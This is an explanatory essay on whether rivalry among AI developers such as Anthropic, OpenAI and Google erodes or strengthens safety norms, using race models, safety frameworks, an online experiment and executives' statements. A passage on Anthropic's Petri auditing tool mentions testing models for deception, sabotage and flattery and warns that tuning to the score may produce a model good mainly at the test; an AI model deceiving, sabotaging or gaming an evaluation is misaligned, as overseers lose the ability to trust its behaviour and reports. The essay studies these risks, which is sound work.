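# Whether competition between AI developers strengthens or erodes safety norms

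## What the question asks

AI developers are companies that train large general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. They compete for customers, money, staff and the technical lead. Most of the leading developers have promised the public and each other that they will test their models for dangers and hold back any that fail. Keeping those promises takes time and money. Executives, economists and lawyers disagree about whether competition gives developers a reason to keep them or to let them lapse. Other industries faced the same problem decades earlier.

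### The developers and what they compete for

The three leading AI developers at the end of 2026 are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which sells Grok, also have their own models, but Pejic (2026) judges in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* that they have little weight in the market. Microsoft and Amazon work mostly with other companies' models.

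Observers disagree about how close the leading developers are. Pejic, writing on 4 December, sees a contest between Anthropic and Google, with OpenAI slipping. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter against OpenAI's $10 billion, and OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times as large, though the two companies keep their accounts differently. Eight days earlier, Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, described a race between Anthropic and OpenAI. He put them level on model scores and close on annualised revenue ($81 billion against about $70 billion) and value (about $1.2 trillion against $1.25 trillion). How close the firms are matters for safety because a firm that is level with its rival has more reason to hurry than one that is far ahead or too far behind to catch up.

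Business customers are currently the most valuable to win. By Pejic's figures, Anthropic takes 55% of what companies spend on direct access to language models, nearly double OpenAI's share, while ChatGPT still leads among consumers. Capital matters almost as much, since training a leading model requires enormous data centres and Pejic thinks extra money often directly improves the model. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* (Fore, 2026). At the listing price, the average Anthropic employee's stake was worth more than $40 million, which gives some idea of what developers must offer to recruit staff. Fore also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claims many recruits chose the company for some responsible practice it was known for. If so, developers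 compete partly on safety, though competition may also weaken it.

### Competitive pressure

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, defines "competitive pressure" as how much each additional unit of effort would raise a firm's chance of winning if its rivals' effort stayed the same. The pressure is high if ten more engineers would raise a firm's chance of releasing the best model from 50 to 60 per cent, but very low if they would raise it only from 95 to 95.5 per cent.

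The slope is flat when luck decides the contest, or when one firm is so far ahead or behind that effort makes no difference. It is steep when the firms are close and effort reliably improves performance. Parekh's scoreboard therefore implies strong pressure on both OpenAI and Anthropic. Pejic's account implies that the pressure would be strongest between Anthropic and Google, and would weaken for OpenAI if it fell too far behind to catch up.

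The slope matters for safety because money spent on winning can't also be spent on safety. Suppose a firm divides a fixed budget between *x*, which it spends on winning, and *s*, which it spends on safety work that does nothing for sales. Let *p* be its chance of winning and *V* what winning is worth to it. The firm does best when *V* · ∂*p*/∂*x*, the gain from the last dollar spent on winning, equals the gain it sees in the last dollar spent on safety. If the slope ∂*p*/∂*x* rises, the firm moves money from *s* to *x* until the two gains are equal again. A conscientious firm, which values safety more, starts with a larger *s* but also cuts it when the slope rises.

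This depends on two conditions. First, there must be a real trade-off, in which money or time spent on safety could have gone into winning instead. Second, "safety" must be understood narrowly. Much safety work also improves the product, since customers want a model that does what they ask, and competition will produce that work on its own. Dafoe therefore treats safety as what remains after everything that helps performance has been removed. Disputes about safety norms are mostly about this remainder.

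Dafoe adds that the pressure can lead a firm to accept more danger even when the danger is only to itself. He compares the situation to an auction in which every bidder pays its bid, win or lose, so bidders spend more as the prize becomes more valuable. He also warns that models of such contests are complicated and often give counter-intuitive results, so the slope is more useful as a guide to what to look for than as a forecast.

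*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, points out that AI development may be a perpetual race, in which winning means staying ahead rather than reaching a finishing line. Companies would still have an incentive to speed up, especially when the gap between them is small. The paper adds that the wider the front-runner's lead, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed, which agrees with Dafoe's flat slope.

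### Norms, free riders and sanctions

A safety norm is a standard of care that firms in an industry expect of each other, whether or not the law requires it. An example is the expectation that a developer will check, before releasing a model, whether it would help an amateur make a biological weapon.

Norms of this kind exist largely because of externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) gives the example of a factory that pollutes a river and does not pay for the ruined fishery downstream. Askell and colleagues use a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as the cars' buyers. The equivalent for AI would be a hospital that loses its records to an attacker who used an AI model. The hospital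 was never a customer of the model's developer, so it cannot respond by taking its business elsewhere.

A firm free rides when it benefits from a shared programme's reputation without doing the work required of members. For example, a developer free rides if it skips expensive tests while the public trusts AI products because other developers run those tests. Adverse selection occurs when a programme without checks tends to attract the firms that most need to improve their image. For instance, a company with a bad accident record signs a safety pledge that nobody enforces in order to look like its more careful competitors. Free riding leaves the programme short of effort, and adverse selection also means that outsiders can no longer infer from membership that a firm is careful.

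A sanction is a penalty for breaking a shared rule. Lenox describes how lobstermen in some New England harbours cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfished. Companies have fewer options. They may not destroy a competitor's property, antitrust law forbids them to organise a boycott, and a member that dislikes its punishment can leave a voluntary programme. This is the main reason Lenox doubts that such programmes work without explicit penalties. The same doubt applies to AI, where all the early promises were voluntary.

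### What the developers have promised

Most of the promises concern "frontier" models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances, and lawmakers have tried to fix the definition by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in European Union law and 10²⁶ in California and New York (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*).

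A frontier safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing its most capable models and for what it will do if they prove dangerous. The developer typically names a dangerous ability, such as helping with a cyberattack on a power grid, describes the test results that would count as a warning, and commits to adding safeguards or delaying release if a model produces those results. Sixteen companies agreed to write such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, later counted 12 major developers that had published one.

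A system card, also known as a model card, is the document a developer publishes with a particular model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. The card gives some evidence of whether the developer kept the promises in its framework, so a reader can compare the two and look for tests that the developer promised but did not report. This comparison is limited because the same company writes both documents and can revise the framework when it likes.

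The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing AI developers have to a trade association for safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Our mission* page describes a non-profit that is funded by members' fees, governed by a board of their representatives, and does not lobby. It collects good practice, supports research and shares information about risks between companies, governments and academics. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, a firm that wants to join must publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing risk, show that its reviews can delay or suspend a release, and commit money for at least three years. These conditions are substantial, but they govern entry. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) notes that the Forum has no legal authority or government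 overseer and that membership is voluntary; Musk's xAI, the developer of Grok, had not joined. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the three companies plan a separate standards body.

All this began as voluntary partly because President Biden met seven AI companies in 2023 to seek voluntary safeguards. Four of them announced the Forum the following week, according to AIwire's *Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic Form Coalition for Responsible AI*. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, recalls that AI still looked like an ordinary consumer technology in those years. Few policymakers saw a need for strict rules, and good rules were hard to draft because nobody knew what form the dangers would take. Safety advocates, including his own company, settled for measures such as transparency laws. Thomas adds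 that legislation moves far more slowly than AI and that the companies hold most of the knowledge a regulator would need.

Lenox's work suggests a less flattering reason. Industries often make voluntary commitments to avoid regulation, by showing legislators that they can police themselves. Amodei runs one of the firms in question. Both his account and Lenox's fit the events, and probably both motives were at work. The laws that Rijo describes have since added legal requirements to the voluntary commitments, though a developer can still choose to go well beyond those requirements and can later stop doing so.

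### Three meanings of "race"

People who speak of an "AI race" may mean rivalry between firms, rivalry between states, or speed. Each of these can occur without the others. For example, a company with no competitors could still build AI faster than anyone could make it safe, and firms in fierce competition could all move slowly if they were under a common limit.

The debate over slowing down, which took up much of the autumn of 2026, shows the difference. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in what models can do, and proposed separate steps for a company acting alone, for companies in democratic countries acting together, and for governments dealing with authoritarian states. In November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). That was one firm's decision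 about speed, and the firm still had competitors. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argued in response that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an agreement between the two countries is probably necessary, which American companies could not supply by setting standards for one another.

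The question is about rivalry between firms. National governments and the pace of development are relevant where they change what a firm gains or loses by keeping a safety norm, as when an executive argues that a cautious American company would only hand the lead to a Chinese one.

### Three answers and two test cases

Some argue that competition erodes safety norms because a firm that takes time over safety falls behind one that does not. Others argue that it strengthens them because customers, recruits and regulators favour the firm with the higher standard until its rivals have to match it. A third group holds that the effect depends on whether firms share the damage when one fails, can see each other's conduct, and can be penalised for breaking the rules.

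People do not fall neatly into camps on this question. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which one firm's higher standard pulls the others up. In the same essay, he warns of a "race to the bottom", in which each firm cuts safety effort because its rivals might, until all are less safe than any of them wanted. Karpf (2026), a sharp critic of Amodei, entirely agrees with this warning in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He remarks that Amodei's company is currently winning the race Amodei complains about, and he disputes whether the industry should police itself.

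The existence of frameworks and system cards cannot show whether competition strengthens or erodes safety norms. A firm might publish a framework because it means to follow it, because a rival published one first, or because publishing one is an easy way to look responsible. Outsiders can tell which reason applies only when following the framework requires a significant sacrifice. AI developers have a short record of facing such choices, so researchers turn to industries with longer records.

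Chemicals and nuclear power are the usual choices because in both industries one company's accident can damage every company's reputation. When gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, Lenox notes, the share prices of other chemical firms fell too. Companies in both industries responded to disasters with shared safety programmes, but the chemical makers' Responsible Care began without penalties, while the nuclear operators' Institute of Nuclear Power Operations could back its inspections with them. Comparing the two could show what penalties add when companies already share a risk to their reputations. The comparison is rough because American nuclear operators also answer to a federal regulator, as Thomas points out, so the institute alone doesn't explain their behaviour. Also, neither industry was replacing its main product every few months.

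## The case that rivalry erodes safety norms

People who think rivalry erodes safety norms argue that even a developer that would prefer to test its models properly will cut the tests because it expects to lose otherwise, and that its rival reasons the same way. Their argument does not depend on any developer being reckless.

### Two developers and one prize

Two developers race to release a product, and the winner gets a prize of 100. Each can test carefully or cut its tests. The winner's system has a 2% chance of causing a disaster if it was tested carefully and a 10% chance if its tests were cut. If both developers make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one cuts its tests, that one wins 70% of the time. If a disaster happens, the winner loses 200 and the other developer loses nothing.

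Winning with careful testing is then worth 100 − 0.02 × 200 = 96, and winning with fewer tests is worth 100 − 0.10 × 200 = 80. Against a careful rival, a developer can expect 48 (half of 96) if it tests carefully and 56 (70% of 80) if it runs fewer tests. Against a rival that runs fewer tests, it can expect 28.8 (30% of 96) if it tests carefully and 40 (half of 80) if it also runs fewer. Running fewer tests is the better choice in both cases, so both developers do it and expect 40 each, although both could have expected 48 by testing carefully. Their chances of winning are still equal, but the chance of a disaster is five times as high. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A developer with no rival would have tested carefully, since it would win either way and 96 is more than 80.

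The outcome changes if a disaster costs the winner more. The table gives what a developer can expect from each choice.

| Cost of a disaster to the winner | Rival careful: test carefully | Rival careful: cut tests | Rival cuts: test carefully | Rival cuts: cut tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 48 | 56 | 28.8 | 40 |
| 400 | 46 | 42 | 27.6 | 30 |
| 600 | 44 | 28 | 26.4 | 20 |

Let *L* be the cost. Against a careful rival, taking care and cutting corners are equally good when 0.5(100 − 0.02*L*) = 0.7(100 − 0.10*L*), which gives an *L* of about 333. Against a corner-cutter, the condition is 0.3(100 − 0.02*L*) = 0.5(100 − 0.10*L*), which gives about 455. Whatever its rival does, a developer does better to cut corners if *L* is below 333 and to take care if *L* is above 455. Between the two values, each developer does best by doing whatever it expects the other to do.

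Norms matter in that middle range. At a cost of 400, a developer should test carefully if it thinks there is more than a 37.5% chance that its rival will. Both developers could switch from cutting corners to testing carefully, with no change in the technology or the prize, if each had reason to expect the other to test too. They could also switch back if one visible lapse made each doubt the other. At costs below 333, each firm gains by breaking a norm that has no penalties.

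Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found the same three ranges in a much richer model. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. In an equilibrium, neither firm gains by changing course alone. At low risk, racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint is not. At intermediate risk both are equilibria, and at high risk only restraint is. Faster progress in safety and more patient firms favour restraint. Secrecy works against it, because a firm that can hide new capabilities until release can build a lead before its rival can respond.

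A pessimist about AI must therefore show that developers are in the lowest range, or that they are in the middle range and expect the worst of each other.

### Why the usual incentives may be too weak

Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, and they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers make established industries pay for more of the harm they cause. In the example, these institutions raise *L* above the point where cutting back on safety is profitable.

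Askell and colleagues expect all of these pressures to be weaker for AI. Customers cannot easily tell how safe a complex model is, and developers themselves may not know. A regulator with poor information may be too strict or too lax, and a company that dislikes the result can often move abroad. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are so diffuse that a court could hardly hold one company responsible. In the largest disasters, the harm could exceed everything a company has to lose, and the company may give too little weight to the excess. Askell and colleagues wrote before there were laws on frontier models, so the regulatory part of their argument is weaker now.

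The two developers face what is called a collective action problem. Such problems between companies often benefit everyone else, as when a price war lowers prices for customers. But when companies race to cut safety, people outside the industry bear some of the harm.

The paper lists five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and most of them correspond to numbers in the example. Firms cooperate more readily when they trust each other, when they gain a lot by all being careful (48 each), and when they lose a lot by all being careless (40 each, a weak deterrent). It also helps if a careful firm loses little when its rival cheats (here it drops from 48 to 28.8) and if the cheat gains little (here it rises only from 48 to 56). Cutting tests gains a developer 8 if its rival is careful and 11.2 if its rival is not, so the fear of falling behind is a stronger motive than the hope of getting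 ahead.

Askell and colleagues add that firms can cooperate on safety and still compete on everything else. They do not believe companies care only about profit, but they assume it in order to study a bad case.

### More rivals, and rivals who know more

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that later writers on AI races cite most often. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Each team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

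Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. A team that gives up a little safety raises its chance of winning by the same amount however many teams compete. The extra danger affects it only if it wins, which has probability 1/*n*. Adding teams therefore lowers a team's expected harm from cutting corners without reducing the benefit. In equilibrium, each team chooses a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1 (full safety). With *μ* and *e* both at 1, the probability of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

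The risk is higher when teams know each other's ability. The best team then needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the second-best, and it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*. A team with a narrow lead takes almost no precautions. With the same values as before, this knowledge raises the risk from 50% to 67% for two teams and from 80% to 83% for five. However, adding teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own ability and ability matters far more than corner-cutting. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

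Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information has not held up well, though their warning about narrow leads has held up better. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied states racing for a dangerous military technology and found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is enough to win. According to Emery-Xu's summary of the paper, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge except in those decisive races. Fudenberg and Koh also favour openness. In their model, firms can watch each other and respond, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once. AI developers release models every few months and follow each other's results closely, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model.

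Researchers at the University of Chicago and Vanderbilt University used a different model and reached the same conclusion about the number of competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) divide a fixed pool of resources among firms, each of which splits its share between speed and safety. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people.) In their model, when the same pool is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

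Once enough firms are competing, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". In the example of the two developers, suppose each now loses 600 in a disaster, whoever causes it. If both cut their tests, each can expect 50 − 0.10 × 600 = −10, and both would be better off if the race had never begun. A developer that returned to careful testing alone would expect −15.6, because it would usually lose the race and might still suffer from its rival's disaster. If both tested carefully, each could expect 38. An executive in this position could spend billions on the race while sincerely warning the public about it and asking for rules that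 bind everyone.

*Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three authors, found that adding competitors has the opposite effect. In its model, danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, and further competitors make everyone less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium. The models therefore give stronger support to the claim that a race is more dangerous than a monopoly than to the claim that five developers are more dangerous than three.

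Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the size of these effects with a model in which three developers each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems and one that outperforms top human scientists in every field. Racing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe. One developer that slows down alone achieves far less, since its rivals slow only part of the way. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a more optimistic result, in which a firm that can credibly commit to caution leads its competitors to slow down too.

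Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition at whatever level makes developers race as fast as that scenario assumes. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, and the results are not evidence of how strong real competition is. The model is more useful for comparing policies. In it, making every developer spend 25% of its computing power on safety, instead of 5%, lowers the risk only from 75% to 53.6%, because developers continue to race. If that is roughly right, a norm about how much testing to do reduces risk much less than a norm about pace. The accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers safety controls and audits but not pace.

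### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else

Rivalry can also make firms too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms deciding whether to release a product now or test it for a period first. The product is unsafe with probability *λ*. A firm alone in the market earns 1 per period if its product is safe and pays *L* in liability if it is not. If the first firm to release has a safe product, it later keeps a share *k* of the market, where *k* is more than half.

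Suppose testing would reveal any danger. Two firms acting together would then test first whenever immediate release loses money on average. A firm that acts alone while its rival tests also counts the market share it would capture. Compared with waiting, its gain from releasing at once is

(1 − *λ*) − *λL* + *δ*(*k* − ½) × Pr(both products are safe),

where *δ* is the weight it gives to later profits. Take a 10% chance that a product is unsafe, a liability of 10, equal weight on both periods, an early entrant's share of 70%, and products whose risks are unrelated. Immediate release loses 0.1 on average, but the extra share is worth 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.162, so rushing pays. It pays the rival as well. Both release untested products and divide the market equally, and each is 0.05 worse off than if both had tested.

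The temptation is greater when the two products are similar, because they are then more likely to both be safe and the developers have more market share to compete for. Choi and colleagues think this applies to AI, since developers use similar methods and often build on the same few models.

The same resemblance can have the opposite effect when tests are poor. A rival's release then becomes the best available test, so each firm wants the other to go first. Both may hold back a product that they would have released if they had acted together. As the probability of danger rises in the model, firms first release too early, then release too little, and finally release nothing, with or without competition. Choi and colleagues also find cases where a firm releases early only because it expects its rival to, which they call fear of missing out. In these cases, both firms could equally well wait,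 as in the middle range of the two-developer example.

### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han reported how people behave in a technology race when real money is at stake. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished and 338 were included in the main analysis. Each participant played one opponent, with both acting as companies in the race.

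In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe one and a half. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they were level. But a winner who had played Unsafe might lose everything. The chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. Losers always kept their small earnings from the rounds.

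Participants chose Unsafe 58% of the time on average. The rate was 56% both in the group with a 60% maximum and in the group with a 90% maximum, although the researchers had registered a prediction before the experiment that people would play more safely with the higher maximum. A group that the researchers added later, with a maximum of only 10%, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. A separate test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

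Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had done so on the last move. The odds were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high as after a Safe move, depending on which other factors the researchers took into account. A player who chose Unsafe half the time after a Safe move would therefore choose it about 65 to 70% of the time after an Unsafe one. The effect was weaker in the statistical model the researchers had registered in advance, with odds about 1.3 times as high, and chance could more easily explain it (*p* = 0.057).

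The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each further step they were behind. This result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out players' first moves. After a round in which a player had chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates point the other way, and players who were ahead were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. The experiment is better evidence that people copy their rivals than that they take more risks when they fall behind.

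Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that, if players could only be always Safe or always Unsafe, both playing Unsafe would be the only equilibrium below a maximum risk of about 52%, and both playing Safe would be the only one above about 92%. Between those levels either could last, so one would expect players to copy each other. The study's 60% and 90% groups both fall in this range, which may be why the extra risk made so little difference while the opponent's behaviour mattered. This interpretation is after the fact, and the researchers' predictions change once they allow players to start Safe and then copy.

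Some features of the game limit how far its results apply to companies. Every participant had a rival. Without a comparison group that had none, the experiment cannot show that rivalry caused the unsafe choices. The unsafe option also paid more in every round, even leaving the race aside. A setback could harm only the player who caused it. A twenty-minute game for a few pounds is also very different from a decision such as Anthropic's revision of its safety policy in 2026.

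In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game and versions of it with three to five players. The models followed no common strategy, and adding competitors had no consistent effect. Some models could state the rules but lost track of the score, so their play is poor evidence about strategy.

### What the argument takes for granted

Most of these models assume that the winner gets much more than anyone else. The two-developer example gives the loser nothing, and its result depends heavily on that assumption. In the version where only the winner loses 200 in a disaster, if the runner-up earns 40, a developer no longer gains by cutting tests when its rival is careful. If the runner-up earns more than 56, a developer does better by being careful whatever its rival does. Coming second in AI is currently worth a lot, since Anthropic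 and OpenAI are close on revenue in Parekh's scoreboard.

The pessimist can reply that developers are competing for a lasting lead rather than for today's revenue. Choi and colleagues give three reasons an early lead might grow: users supply data that improves the model, a better model helps to program its successor, and customers find it troublesome to leave an assistant that has learned their habits. But Askell and colleagues note that latecomers in many markets do better than pioneers, and they limit their own argument to cases where going first brings at least a moderate advantage. A RAND report on AGI leaves open whether rivals will catch up through investment and imitation, as they have with earlier technologies, or whether AGI will be different. Executives' beliefs may matter more than who is right, because developers who expect a permanent winner will race to become it even if no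 lead can be permanent.

The argument also depends on safety work slowing developers down. In the example, cutting tests raises a developer's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. If it raised the chance only to 60%, a developer that cut tests alone would expect 60% of 80, which is 48, the same as it would get by being careful. The example would then no longer be a prisoner's dilemma, and trust would nearly be enough to keep both developers careful. The models assume this trade-off and don't measure it, so evidence of how long tests delay real releases would do more to settle the question than another model. The trade-off would also shrink if customers rewarded safety, though CNAS (2026), an American think tank, finds that demand for safety varies between markets.

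The remaining assumption is that developers escape most of the harm they cause. This is plausible for large disasters, but it would be a problem even without rivals. Choi and colleagues show that even a monopolist releases its product at the wrong time unless its liability is set correctly. The correct level is *D*/(1 + *C*), where *D* is the harm to society and *C* is what consumers gain from a safe product for each unit of the firm's profit. If customers gain as much as the firm does, the firm should bear half the harm. Full liability would make it too cautious, because it would pay for all the damage but receive only part of the benefit. With less than half, it would release too readily even without competitors.

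Some of the carelessness blamed on rivalry would therefore remain even if all the developers merged. In the two-developer example, a lone developer tests carefully only because testing costs it nothing. If testing cost 20, its expected payoff would be 76 with tests and 80 without, so it would skip them. In Gan's model, the contest for the prize accounts for roughly 65% of the extra catastrophe risk from racing when the risk at full speed is 75%, and about 44% when that risk is 25%. The rest arises because each developer ignores the danger its speed creates for the others.

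In the example, developers can have less reason to take care when a disaster at one hurts both. If both suffer the same loss whoever causes the disaster, that loss must exceed about 833 before taking care is a developer's best choice whatever its rival does. The threshold is 455 when the winner alone suffers. It is higher with shared damage because a careful developer has less to protect if its rival may cause a disaster anyway. Between about 357 and 833, each developer does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Shared damage therefore makes the range in which a norm could hold much wider, but it gives neither developer a reason to trust the other.

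## The case that rivalry raises safety norms

People who think rivalry raises safety norms expect care to help a firm win, since customers and recruits prefer firms they can trust and courts can make careless firms pay damages. They therefore dispute the two-developer example, in which a developer that tests carefully reduces its chance of winning. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, called the choice between speed and safe products "a false choice", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (2026). He thinks companies should pause if they notice that a product is unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can".

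### Alignment as part of the product

In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Will Rinehart (2026), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that competition produces alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want from it. He says the pressure to release better models has given companies strong reasons to build better tools for finding and correcting bad behaviour in those models. He is responding to a man he met who feared that the same pressure would lead companies to skimp on testing.

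Rinehart's main example is Petri, a tool from Anthropic in which one AI model tests another. The auditor model holds realistic conversations with its target to try to draw out deception, sabotage, flattery or help with misuse. A separate model then scores the result. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment work, called this the first "alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning that engineers can change a model, check the score and keep whatever improves it. According to Rinehart, misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025 while models became more capable. He says Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all made significant progress, but xAI was "a different story altogether".

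Rinehart takes his theory from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that nobody knows in advance which precautions will work. People find out by building things, testing them and correcting what goes wrong, and each correction makes the next one easier. On this view, a developer that stops because its next step might be dangerous also gives up the knowledge it would need to manage that danger.

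This mechanism works only if buyers want the behaviour that the audits reward. They plainly want models that avoid deception and sabotage, since no company wants an agent that lies to it about its accounts. It is less clear that they want less flattery, because many people enjoy it. Refusing to help with misuse is the hardest case, since the user who asks for that help is the customer. A good score must also predict good behaviour outside the test, and engineers who keep whatever improves the score may end up with a model that does well mainly on the test. Rinehart himself warns that the trend may not continue after the next large jump in capability.

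The falling scores suggest that intense competition in 2025 did not stop three leading developers from improving on at least one measure of safety. They don't show that competition caused the improvement. All the developers, including xAI, had rivals, so rivalry can't explain why xAI differed from the others.

### An example that rivals have to match

According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), its founders started the company because they thought AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions and were not confident that it would go well. One of Anthropic's reasons for joining the race despite that worry is the "race to the top". In September 2023 it published a policy of pausing training if its safeguards fell behind its models, and it hoped other developers would adopt similar policies. Each developer would then have to solve its safety problems before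 it could train a more powerful model, which would make safety work part of competing.

Rivals adopt the leader's standard because they lose something if they don't. They might lose recruits, if Amodei is right about why people join Anthropic, and they might lose public goodwill. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days.

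The two-developer example shows roughly how large the reward for care has to be. Suppose customers and recruits favour the careful developer enough to lower a careless rival's chance of winning from 70% to 55%. Care is then the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival is careful, cutting tests is worth 44 (55% of 80), which is less than the 48 from being careful too. If the rival cuts tests, being careful gives a 45% chance of winning and is worth 43.2, which is more than the 40 from cutting tests too.

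A leader could therefore escape the bad outcome by testing carefully on its own, and it would gain again when its rival did the same. Customers and recruits only have to shift the odds toward the careful developer by about 12 percentage points, even if that doesn't make it the favourite. But they have to know which developer is careful. If only half of them can tell, a shift of 15 points shrinks to 7.5, and a developer would again gain by cutting tests.

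Matuschak complains in *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's founding statement, that the statement does not discuss anyone's incentives. He asks why other developers would take notice of the safety work Anthropic publishes, and why its own founders, funders and employees would resist the pressure to speed up. Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon shows why he might ask. Only hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, though critics think its agreement leaves broad room for military use. Anthropic's stand brought it more downloads but did not stop the Pentagon from finding another supplier.

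Anthropic's own rules also limit the example it sets. Axios reported that the company revised its safety policy at about the same time, and now promises to delay a dangerous model only while it believes it has a significant lead. There is a sensible reason for this, since a developer that stops while it is behind may lose its customers to a less careful competitor. But it means Anthropic may stop setting the example when the leading developers are level, which is when the pressure on all of them is greatest.

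Competition for recruits and employees may do more to raise safety norms than competition for customers. Recruits and employees can see much more of what happens inside a developer, and some of them care about harm to people who will never buy its products. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who resigned in early September 2026, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". This public protest suggests that staff can press even the company with the leading reputation for safety to do more. But an employee with a large shareholding has a strong reason not to slow the company down.

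### Competition and the courts

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks each developer already has enough reason to be careful. He argued this in a post on X on 15 September 2026, days after Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had quickly supported that proposal, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach on an AI slowdown* (2026).

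Zuckerberg (2026) argued that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind" because people won't want agents that don't do what they ask, and that developers also face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. He added that Meta had held back Muse, its personal agent, for several months to work on safety and security, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Later that month, he told NBC News that he saw no need for "some kind of industrywide coordination" (The Express Tribune, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026). He said a developer that finds a problem can take the time it needs to deal with it.

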